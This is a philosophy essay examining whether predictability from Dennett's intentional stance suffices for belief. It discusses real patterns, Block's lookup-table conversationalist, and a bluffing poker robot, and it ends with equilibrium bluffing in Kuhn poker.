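Robert Nozick objected that this pattern might exist only for observers as limited as we are. He imagined Martians so intelligent that people are as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers. By following every particle on Wall Street, they can predict days ahead the ink marks on the tape that reports the closing Dow Jones average, without ever supposing that anyone believes or wants anything. If the Martians miss nothing, people seem to be believers only from the point of view of those who cannot do the physics.

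Dennett replies that the Martians do miss something. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate as he speaks. He could have dialled with another finger or worded the order differently, or somebody else could have placed it, and the effect on the market would have been the same. Martians who do not see this have missed a real pattern, like someone who has examined one spark plug in great detail without realising that plugs of other designs would work in the same socket.

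This reply underestimates the Martians. If they can calculate what will happen, they can also calculate that the market would have responded the same way if the broker had used his other hand. But they have no short way to describe what all these orders have in common. In *Get Real*, Dennett (1994) grants that an enormously long list of physical conditions could match the predictive power of any intentional description. He does not think this makes beliefs unreal, since one could in principle draw up a similar list for "is a herbivore", and herbivores are real.

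In Dennett's second example, a Martian and an Earthling compete to predict what will happen after Mrs Gardner answers the telephone in her kitchen. They hear her ask whether her caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and then tell him to pick up a bottle of wine and drive carefully. The Earthling predicts that within an hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle in a paper bag. This success looks like magic to the Martian, who makes the same prediction only after calculating a vast number of physical interactions, including the braking that prevents a collision at a junction five miles away.

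A member of Dennett's audience in Oxford objected that the Martian could predict the Earthling too, as one more physical object, and so would not be surprised by what the Earthling said. Dennett answered that the Martian would then see the Earthling's prediction appear word by word, as if on a Ouija board, but would still not understand how a mechanism with access to so little of the relevant information had produced a true sentence.

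The Earthling's speed shows that the intentional stance is convenient, but the contest also shows that the outcome is stable. The driver would have waited at a red light, gone round a blocked road, or tried a second shop if the first had no wine. In each case he would have arrived with the bottle, whether or not anyone finds it useful to describe him as wanting to. The Martians could check this by repeating their calculations with the lights at red. The example therefore supports the claim that there is an objective pattern, but it does not yet show that the pattern consists of beliefs and desires.

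Dennett himself points out a flaw in the story. A Martian who competes against an Earthling is already treating him as someone who makes predictions and wants to win. Dennett thinks any beings who theorise and communicate must see themselves as intentional systems, so the Martians must have the concept of belief, even if they fail to apply it to us.

In *Get Real*, Dennett says he has improved on the example with a riddle about two black boxes, from his book *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*. Pressing one button on the first box makes a red light flash on the second, and pressing another makes a green light flash, although the signal between the boxes is different each time. One button sends a statement that the first box's program classes as true, and the other sends one that it classes as false. The second box checks each statement against its own store of information. Super-physicists could predict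 every flash, but they could not explain the simple rule connecting the buttons to the lights without treating the signals as true or false statements. This case doesn't depend on human weakness at arithmetic, so it answers Nozick better than the contest does.

### Patterns in noisy data

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett tries to make the idea of an objective pattern precise. He had a program print six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. In the intended pattern, which he called *bar code*, every row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, giving five black bars across the frame. The program then added a different amount of random error, or *noise*, to most of the frames.

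The simplest way to send someone a frame is to list the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits. Dennett borrows the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's idea that data are random if no description of them is shorter than such a list. The data contain a real pattern if a shorter description exists, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". For the frame with the least noise, one can give a shorter description by describing the bars and then listing the few dots that are the wrong colour.

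We can estimate how much this saves. If each dot has a chance *p* of being the wrong colour, then the most efficient way to record the errors in a frame takes, on average,

900 × [p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))] bits.

| Frame | Noise | Bits needed to record the errors |
|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | about 73 |
| B | 10% | about 422 |
| A and C | 25% | about 730 |
| E | 33% | about 823 |
| F | 50% | 900 |

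Stating the bar-code rule takes some further bits, the same number for every frame. The saving is large for D, small for E and zero for F, although the same program produced all six frames. At F's 50 per cent noise, the rule is no help in predicting the colour of any dot, and Dennett therefore denies that F contains a hidden bar code. The saving also depends on coding the errors efficiently. Giving the position of an error takes about ten bits, so a plain list of the 90 or so errors in B would already be as long as the full listing.

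For some purposes "bar code with 25 per cent noise" is a good enough description, and A and C then count as the same pattern even though different dots are wrong in each. A pattern can also be real even when nobody notices it. If someone rewrote the dots of frame B as a string of digits in base sixteen, the bars would no longer be visible, but the same short description of the data would still be available.

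In "Pattern and Being", John Haugeland objected that Dennett was using two ideas of pattern, one tied to someone who can recognise the pattern and the other supposed to be independent of any particular observer. Dennett replied that if a pattern is compressible, *some* possible observer could in principle recognise it, and that by recognition he had meant only responding differently to different things. Haugeland wanted recognition to involve more. According to *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*, he connects objectivity with the standards that make a domain what it is, as the standards of chess do for chess.

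Dennett's reply keeps patterns objective, but it counts a great many of them as real. McAllister (2026), in *Is any pattern nonreal?*, argues that there are infinitely many ways to divide a set of data into pattern and noise, and that if any of these patterns is real then all of them are. Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test, based on how difficult it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having the pattern. If the system clearly has the pattern, a short program should be able to do this. This seems to be the right kind of restriction. With a long enough codebook, one could interpret the weather as a game of chess, but the structure of the game would come from the codebook.

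### A chess player made of dots

A bar code contains no agents, so Dennett turns to the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each on or off and each with eight neighbours. At every tick of the clock, a cell with exactly three neighbours on turns on or stays on, and a cell with exactly two stays as it is. Every other cell turns off or stays off.

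If the only cells on are three in a horizontal row, the middle one has two neighbours on and stays on, while each end cell has only one and goes off. The cells directly above and below the middle one have three neighbours on, so they come on and the row becomes a column. At the next tick it becomes a row again. A *glider* is a group of five cells that reappears every four ticks in the same arrangement, one square further along a diagonal. No cell moves, but someone who thinks in terms of moving gliders can predict a lot without applying the rule to every cell. These predictions are less reliable than applying the rule, because stray cells can break up a glider.

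In principle, gliders and other such groups can form a general-purpose computer. William Poundstone, who wrote a book on the game, estimated that a self-copying machine containing such a computer would need about 10 trillion cells, and that a screen able to display it would be about three kilometres across. The computer could run a chess program. An observer who worked out which cells represent which moves could then predict the next move by asking what a good player would do, instead of applying the rule to trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks.

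Life is a helpful example because we know its only law and can see every cell. The chess description is therefore not a guess about an undiscovered mechanism, as one might suspect when people explain each other's behaviour. Once observers have settled how to read the cells, they can also use the description to make predictions that could turn out wrong. This is good evidence that a purely physical world can contain patterns that one finds only from the intentional stance. It does not show that the cells want to win, since a critic can accept every prediction and still say that the "player" is only a convenient description.

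### When two interpretations disagree

Different imperfect descriptions of the same data can each capture a real pattern. Suppose a long row of dots comes in blocks of eight. In each block, the first four dots are always black and the last three always white, but the fifth is black or white at random, with equal probability. Jones describes each block as "four black, four white", and Brown as "five black, three white". Each of them is wrong about one dot in sixteen. Listing every dot takes 8 bits per block, but using either description and correcting its errors takes about 2.7. So by Dennett's definition both patterns are real, even though Jones and Brown disagree about the fifth dot in every block and neither can expect to win more often if they bet on it.

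One real pattern may also be more accurate than another. Dennett imagines that Jones sees only bar code in frame E, with 33 per cent noise, while Brown finds some order in the errors and reduces his error rate to 5 per cent. Brown says his pattern is more real. Jones replies that his own system takes much less calculation, so he can make more bets and get just as rich. Dennett uses the same trade-off between accuracy and effort against Paul Churchland, who expects neuroscience to replace talk of beliefs. A full account of the brain would predict more of what people do, but it might be far too cumbersome to use.

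He then applies this to a person he calls Ella. Jones and Brown agree about most of her beliefs and desires, and both usually predict her well. When they disagree, sometimes Jones is right and sometimes Brown is, with no pattern that either could use to improve. Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. Even if she does, Dennett says, this need not show that Brown had the better interpretation. Jones can treat his failure as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. There might be signs of the decision in her brain beforehand, but someone who looked for them would no longer be taking the intentional stance.

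Dennett concludes that there could be "two different, but equally real, patterns" in one person's behaviour, and no further fact about which of them captures her actual beliefs. The philosopher Donald Davidson also accepted that different interpretations can be equally good, but he compared them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Dennett thinks this comparison understates how much interpretations can differ. Converting a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius never changes whether we should expect a pond to freeze, but Jones and Brown disagree about whether Ella will live.

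The row of dots suggests an objection to Dennett's conclusion. A third description, which leaves the colour of the fifth dot open, needs only about one bit a block and is better than either of the others. Perhaps the best interpretation of Ella would also leave her intention open. Dennett could answer that beliefs and desires are harder to separate than dots. Brown may need to ascribe despair to Ella to predict how she treats her friends, and Jones may need to ascribe hope to predict how she spends her money. Leaving out both might remove more successful predictions than errors. This is possible, but Dennett offers no real case of it, and in 1981 he had said that radically different and equally good interpretations were "practically negligible" for human beings.

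Better methods of finding patterns might not settle such a dispute. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a review of a collection of Dennett's essays, mentions a technique for building the smallest model that predicts a signal as well as its patterns allow. But Jones and Brown have each accepted some errors in return for an interpretation that is easy to use, so neither is looking for the most accurate model.

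This kind of indeterminacy does not directly threaten the sufficiency claim, because Ella is very predictable on either interpretation and so counts as having beliefs and desires. But when two interpretations tie as the most predictive, we cannot use Dennett's account of particular beliefs to determine whether she intended to die.

### Can a pattern explain or cause anything?

If having a belief is nothing more than being well predicted by someone who ascribes it, then the belief cannot explain why the prediction succeeded. The philosopher Robert Cummins raised an early form of this objection to Dennett in 1982. It would be similarly strange to say that electrons exist because they explain things, since they must exist to explain anything. Dennett's account may also be circular, because only a believer can make predictions and ascribe beliefs.

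*Real Patterns* gives Dennett an answer to both points. The pattern exists before anyone describes it or uses it to make predictions, and predictions succeed because of it. But appealing to such a pattern may still explain rather little. It is true that sugar dissolved because it is soluble, and this rules out some other explanations, but a chemist would still have most of the process to explain.

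Jerry Fodor thought that the rest of the explanation must lie in sentences in the brain. On his view, a person who believes that there is milk in the fridge has an inner sentence with that meaning, written in a "language of thought". Fatigue, slips and other accidents keep her behaviour from showing the pattern of her beliefs more than roughly. The program made Dennett's six frames in the same way, by first producing a perfect bar code and then obscuring it with noise.

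Dennett shows that a similar pattern can arise in a different way. He made a second set of frames by scattering black dots most thickly around five evenly spaced positions, which gave blurred bands. He then repeatedly picked three dots at random, one above another, and gave all three the colour of the majority. Fairly sharp bars gradually appeared, although he had not started from perfect bars. Dennett suggests that human beliefs look definite for a comparable reason, because what goes on in the brain may be much less definite than the words people have to use to report it.

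The second set of frames shows that Fodor's inference is unsafe, but he may still be right about the brain. In 1981 Dennett himself expected some version of the language of thought to prove correct, because a brain of limited size can learn new words and theories almost without limit, and a language was the only model anyone had of a system that could do this. His point was that we can doubt that there are sentences in the brain without doubting the pattern in behaviour, for which we already have good evidence.

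He also rejects the charge that patterns cause nothing. Suppose a restaurant puts a "Free Lunch" sign in its window. The sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing the message will affect the crowd more than changing the typeface. We have found a cause in the usual experimental way, by varying one thing and observing its effect on another, and that cause involves what passers-by come to believe. One could object that beliefs cause nothing because only the physical events in people's brains do, but the same reasoning would rule out interest rates as a cause of house prices.

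In *Get Real*, Dennett praises Lynne Rudder Baker for explaining why the patterns we see from the intentional stance need not be repeated in the brain. She compares asking where a belief is located to asking where in a person making money takes place. But she also finds a tension in his work. If a woman called Eve reports that it suddenly struck her that she was not alone in the house, Dennett would look for a matching event in her brain and might decide that she was mistaken. Baker asks what he would say if neuroscientists could find no brain state to identify with a supposedly conscious belief. He replies that he would be afraid his whole project was collapsing, but that he would keep the intentional stance and try to explain why people are so wrong about their own minds. So for belief in general, he treats the pattern as more secure than any theory of what produces it.

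### Could beliefs be useful fictions?

*Mental fictionalists* accept that talk about beliefs is useful, and perhaps indispensable, but doubt that it is literally true. They can agree with nearly everything Dennett says about patterns. Economists learn from models of perfectly informed buyers and sellers without concluding that such people exist. The intentional stance likewise starts from an ideal of rationality that no actual person meets.

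Dennett concedes much of this. He discusses Saul Kripke's example of Pierre, who comes to believe in France that the city he calls "Londres" is pretty. Pierre then moves to an ugly part of London and decides that London is not pretty, without realising that it is the same city. Does Pierre believe that London is pretty? Dennett says that we know all about Pierre's state of mind but cannot put it into an exact list of beliefs, because talk of beliefs is a "hugely idealized oversimplification". He does not think this makes Pierre any less of a believer. Biologists similarly don't worry much about whether herring gulls and lesser black-backed gulls are really separate species.

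Dennett uses a comparison with astrology against a different opponent. He imagines Richard Rorty saying that the intentional stance seems to succeed only because people encourage one another to think so. Dennett replies that the same could be said of astrology, except that nobody has ever got rich by betting on its predictions. He adds that a sailor off the coast of Maine does better with a chart of those waters than with a road map of Kansas, because the chart is accurate. This is a good answer to anyone who doubts that the stance predicts successfully, but it is not an objection to fictionalism, because fictionalists agree that it does.

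When critics pressed Dennett on whether beliefs exist, he declined to answer until philosophers could agree about easier cases, such as whether smiles, voices and opportunities exist. This is reasonable if the aim is only to continue studying the mind. But it leaves undefended the claim that predictability is enough for belief, which cannot be true if talk of belief is a fiction.

*Get Real* offers a better defence by comparing believers to magnets. People first classified magnets by what they do, and physicists later discovered how the atoms inside them line up. Dennett thinks we likewise start from what believers do, and then look for whatever inside them accounts for it. If "belief" has always referred to the pattern people rely on to predict each other, then people literally have beliefs, even though the pattern is untidy. This seems a fair account of how we use the word for one another.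 It is less clear how far the account extends, because in people the pattern has always come with a human brain, and we have never had to settle in everyday use whether the pattern would be enough without one.

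## Can something be predictable in this way and still have no mind?

To test whether predictable behaviour is enough for belief, we need a case in which something acts like a person but works quite differently inside. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block describes a machine that can hold a typed conversation as well as a person can but, in his view, "has the intelligence of a toaster".

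By "intelligence" Block means having any thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. He argues against the view that anything that can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types is intelligent. But his machine is also a problem for the claim that predictability is enough for belief and desire. If we can predict the machine as well as we predict a person, and it has no thoughts, then it is an intentional system without beliefs.

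### A machine that looks up its answers

The programmers begin by listing every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. The list is finite because English has a finite number of words and people type at a limited speed. To make the replies convincing, the programmers imagine how a particular person would answer. Block suggests his Aunt Bertha.

When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the interrogator replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and prints the fourth, and so on until the hour is up. In another version, the programmers write just one reply to each possible opening remark, then one reply to each remark that could follow, and so on, so that the conversations form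 a branching tree.

Suppose the interrogator says she has just lost her job. She can expect some sympathy from "Bertha", and if she later asks whether to book an expensive holiday, she can expect the answer to take the lost job into account. She could make similar predictions on any subject, and each would rule out nearly everything the machine might have printed. The machine is therefore usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance.

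Block's machine only matches strings of letters. If it makes a good pun, that is because a programmer thought of the pun and put it on its list. Block compares the machine to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. Anyone who learned his method would stop thinking he was a genius.

Block claims only that at least one way of producing sensible behaviour, looking it up, involves no intelligence. He thinks that if engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, even though intelligent people had designed it. He would also accept Martians as intelligent even if psychologists found that their mental processes differed greatly from human ones.

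*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows that it is not intelligent, and that we need not consider its inner processes. One might point out, for example, that it cannot discuss anything that happened after the programmers finished. Block answers that an intelligent castaway would not know about recent events either, and the programmers could choose to imitate a castaway.

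Block extends the example to a robot, since Dennett's definition covers everything a system does and a machine that only types may seem too limited to refute it. He imagines Martians whose eyes deliver a series of dot pictures, each with a fixed number of black or white cells. Only finitely many such series can occur in a given time, and the same could be true of the other senses. In principle, programmers could list a suitable movement for every possible sequence of sensory input, and a robot that followed the list would act as sensibly as a person in every situation.

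### The size of the table

With 26 letters and a space, there are 27 choices for each character. The number of strings 1,000 characters long is therefore

27^1000 = 10^(1000 × log₁₀27) ≈ 10^1431.

The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Even if each atom could store a whole string, there would be enough atoms for every string of 55 characters but not for every string of 56.

Most of these strings are gibberish, so a list of sensible conversations of the same length would be much shorter. Block starts from an estimate of about 10^30 grammatical twenty-word English sentences and supposes that 10^15 of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, possible conversations. This is more than the earlier figure because an hour's conversation is much longer than 1,000 characters.

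The tree needs less storage because it holds only one reply to each remark, so only the interrogator's 50 sentences multiply the branches, giving (10^15)^50, or 10^750. But if each branch took up one atom, there would be enough atoms for five remarks but not for six.

### Does an impossible machine count?

In *Intentional Systems Theory*, Dennett replies that his definition tacitly covers only things that are physically possible. Nobody could build the table, so it is not a counterexample.

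Block anticipated this reply. He thinks that a definition of intelligence is a claim about the concept, and that a coherent counterexample refutes it even if the counterexample could never exist. He also doubts that his machine is physically impossible. If matter in some part of the universe were infinitely divisible, the whole table might fit into a space the size of a head. A more modest machine could use Basic English, which has only 850 words, and combine a small tree with a few conversational tricks. It would only have to do as well as real people, who misread questions and get bored.

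Such shortcuts would still leave the table too large if the machine depended mainly on it. Even if the interrogator had only 1,000 sensible remarks to choose from at each turn, 50 turns would give 10^150 branches. The machine would have to rely mostly on conversational tricks instead, and these would probably make it harder to predict by treating it as a person. Block admits that shortcuts can only postpone the point at which the table becomes too large. Infinitely divisible matter would remove the limit, but we have no evidence that any exists.

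In *Get Real*, Dennett explains why he won't take such cases seriously. He asks us to suppose that a cow gave birth to something exactly like a shark, atom for atom. If a philosopher asked a biologist whether it was a shark, she would take the question for a laboured joke. Likewise, if physicists found something that attracted iron without the internal alignment of a magnet, they would have more important things to worry about than what to call it.

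Dennett agrees with Fodor that a brain full of sawdust could not sustain beliefs, because a believer needs internal parts that can change state as its opinions change. When he considers whether this requirement is conceptual or physical, he says he is speaking of "serious necessities". If he ever met a plausible believer without such structure, his whole theory of mind would be "sunk", so what to call it would hardly matter.

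This reply defends a weaker claim than Dennett's original one. It may be a law of nature that anything predictable enough has beliefs, and that would cover everything we could ever meet. But Dennett also said that being an intentional system is *all there is* to being a believer, which is a claim about what belief consists in. Block argues in a footnote that if intelligence and sensible behaviour always go together, some mechanism presumably explains why. For instance, intelligence may require a certain cognitive structure that also produces the behaviour. In that case, he says, we should identify intelligence with the structure.

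Dennett can answer that many different structures could produce the same behaviour, so there may be no single structure to identify with belief. This is a fair point, but it does not show that predictability alone is enough for belief. If the laws of physics ensure that a predictable thing has a suitable inner organisation, that organisation may be part of what makes it a believer.

### Thinking in advance

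In his second reply, Dennett grants that the table could exist and places the thinking in the work of compiling it. As a comparison, he imagines Oscar Wilde lying awake composing witty answers to remarks he expects to hear, memorising them, and delivering them at dinner as if they had just occurred to him. The wit would still be Wilde's, even though he had done the work the night before.

But the machine, unlike Wilde, delivers lines that other people wrote. It is closer to another of Block's examples, a man who memorises replies in Chinese although he understands only English. The man's replies may be intelligent, but the intelligence belongs to whoever composed them. The second reply therefore credits the machine's cleverness to its compilers, which is what Block had already said.

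Even this is not quite right for belief. Suppose the interrogator says that her name is Ruth, and half an hour later the machine calls her Ruth. We could have predicted this by attributing to the machine the belief that her name is Ruth. The compilers don't have that belief, because they have never heard of her and prepared similar conversations for people called Sarah and Tom. If anything believes that the interrogator is called Ruth, it is the machine, which keeps track of her name by selecting only conversations that contain it. Dennett could take this as a sign that the machine has beliefs. Block could answer that a bookmark also keeps track of a reader's place without having beliefs.

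The second reply also depends on how the table came about. Block points out that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it. Then nobody would ever have done the thinking, and Dennett could reply only that such an accident is too unlikely to matter.

### The remote-controlled body

The philosopher Christopher Peacocke raised a related objection in his 1983 book *Sense and Content*. He imagined a body that looks and behaves like a person's but is controlled by radio from elsewhere. An observer could predict the body from the intentional stance as easily as she predicts her neighbours. It seems wrong to say the body has beliefs, and one natural explanation is that it lacks the right inner structure.

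Dennett thinks that autonomy, rather than inner structure, determines who the agent is. If one controller operates one body and does nothing else, the two make up a single agent, because the controller learns about the world through the body's eyes and acts through its hands. The distance between them matters no more than the distance between a person's brain and her feet. An observer who credits the body with beliefs has met a believer, but she has missed that the controller is part of it.

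Suppose instead that one controller operates many bodies. None of the bodies is autonomous, so none is an agent in its own right, and the controller is the believer. The bodies' behaviour would often reveal this. If one body is selling a car to another, an observer who takes them for two agents will expect the seller to hold out for a good price. But if the controller wants the second body to have the car, the seller may let it go for a dollar. The observer would predict better by ascribing one set of desires to the controller than by ascribing separate desires to each body.

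But a controller could also play each body as a separate character, with its own memories and loyalties. The seller would then bargain hard, and each body would be voluminously predictable on its own. By Dennett's definition, there would be several intentional systems here, but by the autonomy criterion there would be only one agent. Autonomy is therefore an extra condition, and an observer can't check it just by watching one body. She has to find out where the body's movements are controlled, though she doesn't need to know what the controller is made of or how it works.

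The criterion also conflicts with the Oscar Wilde reply. Block contrasts his machine with a two-way radio, which gives sensible answers only because someone at the other end hears the questions. The people who compiled the machine's table receive no signal from the interrogator, and they could all be dead by the time anyone uses it. The machine is therefore autonomous in a way that Peacocke's body is not. If autonomy settles who the agent is, the agent is the machine, but according to the Wilde reply the compilers did the thinking. Dennett could accept both claims, but then the machine would be an agent that does none of its own thinking, which is what Block set out to describe.

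### Bennett's unity condition

Another condition one could add, besides autonomy, is Bennett's unity condition, which allows talk of beliefs only where it groups together behaviour that no single mechanism unites. He arrives at it by asking why we should explain an animal's movements by its beliefs and desires when a chemical explanation would be more precise and rest on deeper principles. Bennett finds two answers in Dennett's writings. One is that we often don't know the chemistry, and the other is that we need no justification, because we are free to look at things however we like. He thinks the second is what allows thermostats to count as having beliefs. He prefers to answer that the intentional explanation picks out a pattern that the chemical one leaves out.

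The ordinary thermostat fails the condition because a single mechanism accounts for everything it does. Bennett grants that its behaviour has the "bare skeleton" of an explanation by belief and desire, because the thermostat does one thing to bring about another. He denies this of an ordinary vending machine, which does nothing to get coins into itself.

The lookup table is a harder case for Bennett because it passes the unity condition, which the thermostat fails. The condition concerns whether one physical kind of input always leads to one kind of movement, not whether the system follows a single procedure, as the table does. "I've lost my job" and "They let me go on Friday" have no shape or sound in common that could trigger the same response. The table's replies to them are alike only in being suitable things to say to someone who is out of work.

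Bennett also requires that ascribing beliefs give us reason to expect behaviour we haven't yet seen. Suppose we have watched an animal run, swim and climb to get food, and it now has evidence of food it can reach only by digging. We have reason to expect it to dig only if something explains why its mechanisms all tend to get it food. Bennett says the explanation could be that evolution preserved the mechanisms because they fed the animal's ancestors, or that the animal learned from experience what works. He also allows one form of special creation as an explanation.

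The programmers' table has an explanation of this kind, because they chose every reply for its good sense. An accidental table has no such explanation, so someone who knew its origin would have no reason, even after a hundred sensible replies, to expect the next one to be sensible. Her predictions would come true, but only by luck. Bennett's requirement therefore gives us grounds for refusing to treat the accidental table as a believer, but not for refusing to treat the programmers' table as one.

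### Pure and supplemented interpretationism

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) use the philosopher William Child's distinction between two forms of interpretationism. On the *pure* form, anything that we can interpret as having certain beliefs has them. On the *supplemented* form, it must also meet some further conditions. A pure interpretationist can be completely neutral about mechanism, but has to accept that Block's machine has beliefs.

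Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini read Dennett as adding one condition, that describing a system in terms of beliefs must explain it *better* than treating it as a physical object or an artefact. This condition requires no particular inner structure. It is a reasonable way to exclude thermometers, but it does not exclude the table. We would need a copy of the whole table to predict the machine's replies from its design, whereas anyone can work out roughly what Aunt Bertha would say. The table also satisfies the unity condition and the autonomy criterion, which require slightly more of how a system works.

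To exclude the machine, we need a condition on how it arrives at its answers. Dennett suggested one in 1978, in response to an early version of Block's paper at a conference in Cincinnati. He proposed that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, in which each additional step multiplies the resources needed. Block calls this a capitulation, because it makes intelligence depend partly on inner processing.

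It is a small concession, however. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) treats the usual demand to look inside the machine as a retreat to "murkier internal criteria", but the growth of the table with the length of the conversation is something we can calculate. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) turns the same idea into a score. A table with *m* entries of *b* bits each has an "intelligence density" of

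log₂ *m* / (*m* × *b*).

A table of 1,024 entries of 10 bits each therefore scores 10/10,240, or about 0.001, and larger tables score lower. A table that stored a response to every possible 100-word conversation in a vocabulary of 10,000 words would have 10^400 entries and score about 10^−400.

Block objects that "without an exponential explosion" is ambiguous. If it means avoiding the explosion altogether, people may fail the test, since our brains may only delay it for long enough to be useful. If it means delaying the explosion, some version of his machine might pass. A graded score seems to solve this problem, because a brain could do far better than the table without avoiding the explosion completely.

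Block also describes devices that need no enormous table. One is a robot that calculates the path of every particle in a particular person's body and then makes the same movements as that person. It can keep solving the same equations for as long as the conversation lasts. Block thinks that when the person does philosophy, the robot only computes trajectories. In a footnote, he suggests that some such simulators lack minds because the causal relations among their states do not mirror those among our mental states.

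If Dennett adopted that as a general requirement, he would lose most of his neutrality about mechanism and might have to exclude Block's intelligent Martians. Block admits that his case against the simulators is incomplete. It is also much less convincing than his case against the table, since a simulation of a whole body also tracks everything in the brain. Dennett therefore has good reason to add only the condition on efficiency. He could still count brains, Martians and many kinds of machine as believers, but he would have to give up the claim that predictability is all there is to belief.

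## What does the bluffing poker robot show?

People have built poker programs that bluff, though nobody could build Block's table. In *Intentional Systems Theory*, Dennett uses the example of a poker-playing robot that "bluffs its makers" to answer critics who say that machines have no meaning except what people give them. These critics don't mind people saying that a chess computer wants to protect its queen, but they think such talk is metaphorical, or that the computer has only derived intentionality, like a shopping list. The robot's internal states seem to guide its play just as a human player's intentions guide hers, and Dennett says it is hard to see why this would not be original intentionality.

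Dennett's example is very short and doesn't explain how the robot works. It is persuasive partly because the robot bluffs its "makers". Unlike a shopping list, which helps the person who wrote it, the robot takes its designer's money when it bluffs her into folding the better hand.

### The argument in steps

Dennett does not set out his reasoning formally, but it seems to go like this:

1. When the robot bluffs, its internal states guide its play in the way a human player's intentions guide hers.
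2. These states do not serve the robot's makers, because the robot uses them to beat its makers.
3. Nobody has named anything else that original intentionality requires and that the robot's states lack.
4. So there is no good reason to deny that the robot's states have original intentionality.

The conclusion is weaker than the claim that the robot *has* original intentionality, because premise 3 only concerns what critics have named so far. Asking critics to name it in advance makes it harder for them to change the standard once a machine meets it. Mind Hacks' *Dennett on chess and artificial intelligence* (2007) reports people saying that a computer that could beat us at poker would be genuine artificial intelligence. A program had just lost narrowly to two professionals, and the post suggests that "genuine intelligence" may mean whatever computers can't do yet.

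Critics can reject any of the three premises. Lynne Rudder Baker argued in 1981 that computers cannot form intentions, which contradicts premise 1. Those who see everything a robot does as an extension of its designer's agency reject premise 2. Searle rejects premise 3 because he thinks thoughts get their meaning from biological powers of the brain, which running a program does not supply. Anyone who thinks that intending to bluff requires caring about winning also rejects premise 3.

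### What a bluff requires

A player bluffs when she bets on a hand she thinks is probably losing, to make an opponent with a better hand fold. Whether a bet is a bluff therefore depends on what the player believes about her cards. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) repeats an example involving Claude Opus 4.6, a *language model*, or program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. The model held three fours but wrote that it had a king and a queen and no pair. If it had then bet to make its opponent fold, the bet would have been a bluff according to the hand it described, although its actual hand was strong.

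Dennett classifies intentional systems by how many beliefs and desires they can nest inside one another. A *first-order* system has beliefs and desires, but none about beliefs and desires. A *higher-order* system also has beliefs or desires about beliefs and desires, whether its own or someone else's. Poker players can go quite high:

| Order | Example |
|---|---|
| First | She wants to win the pot. |
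| Second | She wants him to believe that she has a king. |
| Third | She wants him to believe that she wants him to call. |
| Fourth | She believes that he suspects that she wants him to believe that she has a king. |
| Fifth | She wants him to think that she believes that he suspects her of wanting him to fold. |

Dennett suspected that most people lose track after five or six orders.

Bluffing, as we ordinarily understand it, seems to require second-order states, since a bluffer wants somebody to believe something false. But a player could make the same bets with only first-order states. Suppose she has noticed that people often fold after a large bet, and has never wondered why. She wants the pot, believes that betting sometimes wins it, and bets. To tell her apart from a player who thinks about her opponent's beliefs, we need a situation in which the two would act differently. If a player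 notices that her opponent has just seen her cards in a mirror, she will give up the bluff if she thinks about what he believes, even if nothing like this has happened to her before, but will bet as usual if she has only noticed that bets lead to folds.

A robot might bluff without representing its own bluffing. Dennett (1995), in *Cog as a Thought Experiment*, describes a videotape that the roboticist Maja Mataric showed of her robots moving around a lab together. She remarked, "They're flocking, but that's not what they think they're doing." Dennett took this as a vivid example of machines succeeding at apparently cognitive tasks without explicitly representing what they were doing. If a poker robot bluffs the way these robots flock, it does bluff, but its internal states are less like a human bluffer's intentions than premise 1 suggests.

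### Bluffing with three cards

Dennett doesn't specify his robot's strategy, but a very small version of poker shows how little a good strategy needs to contain. In Kuhn poker, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn analysed in 1950, two players, say Anna and Ben, use a pack of three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Each puts one chip in the pot and gets one card, which the other can't see. Anna acts first and may bet one more chip or *check*, which means betting nothing. If she checks, Ben may bet or check. When one player bets, the other either calls by matching the bet or folds and loses the pot. If neither folds, the higher card wins.

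*AlphaExploitem* (2026) lists the strategies that form a *Nash equilibrium* in this game, meaning that neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. Anna picks a probability *a* between 0 and 1/3. On her first turn she bets a jack with probability *a* and a king with probability 3*a*, and never bets a queen. She is equally likely to get each card, so if *a* is above 0, one in four of her first-turn bets is a bluff.

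This ratio makes Ben indifferent between calling and folding when he has the queen. If he folds, he loses the chip he has already put in. If he calls, he wins 2 chips when Anna has the jack and loses 2 when she has the king, so his average result is

¼ × 2 + ¾ × (−2) = −1.

If Anna bluffed more often than this, Ben could gain by always calling with the queen, and if she bluffed less often, he could gain by always folding it. Ben calls with the queen one time in three, so Anna does equally well on average whether she bluffs or checks with a jack. When she checks, she always loses 1 chip. When she bets, she loses 2 if Ben has the king and breaks even on average if he has the queen, for an average loss of 1 chip.

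Anna can therefore set *a* to zero and never bluff, without doing any worse. But after Anna checks, Ben has to bet with a jack one time in three and with a king every time, so one in four of his bets is again a bluff. The next table shows what happens if Ben changes how often he bluffs but keeps the rest of his strategy, and Anna plays her best reply.

| How often Ben bets a jack after a check | Anna's average result per hand |
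|---|---|
| Never | wins 1/18 of a chip |
| One time in three | loses 1/18 of a chip |
| Always | wins 1/6 of a chip |

A machine in Ben's seat would therefore have to bluff simply to protect its winnings, whether or not anyone had told it to.

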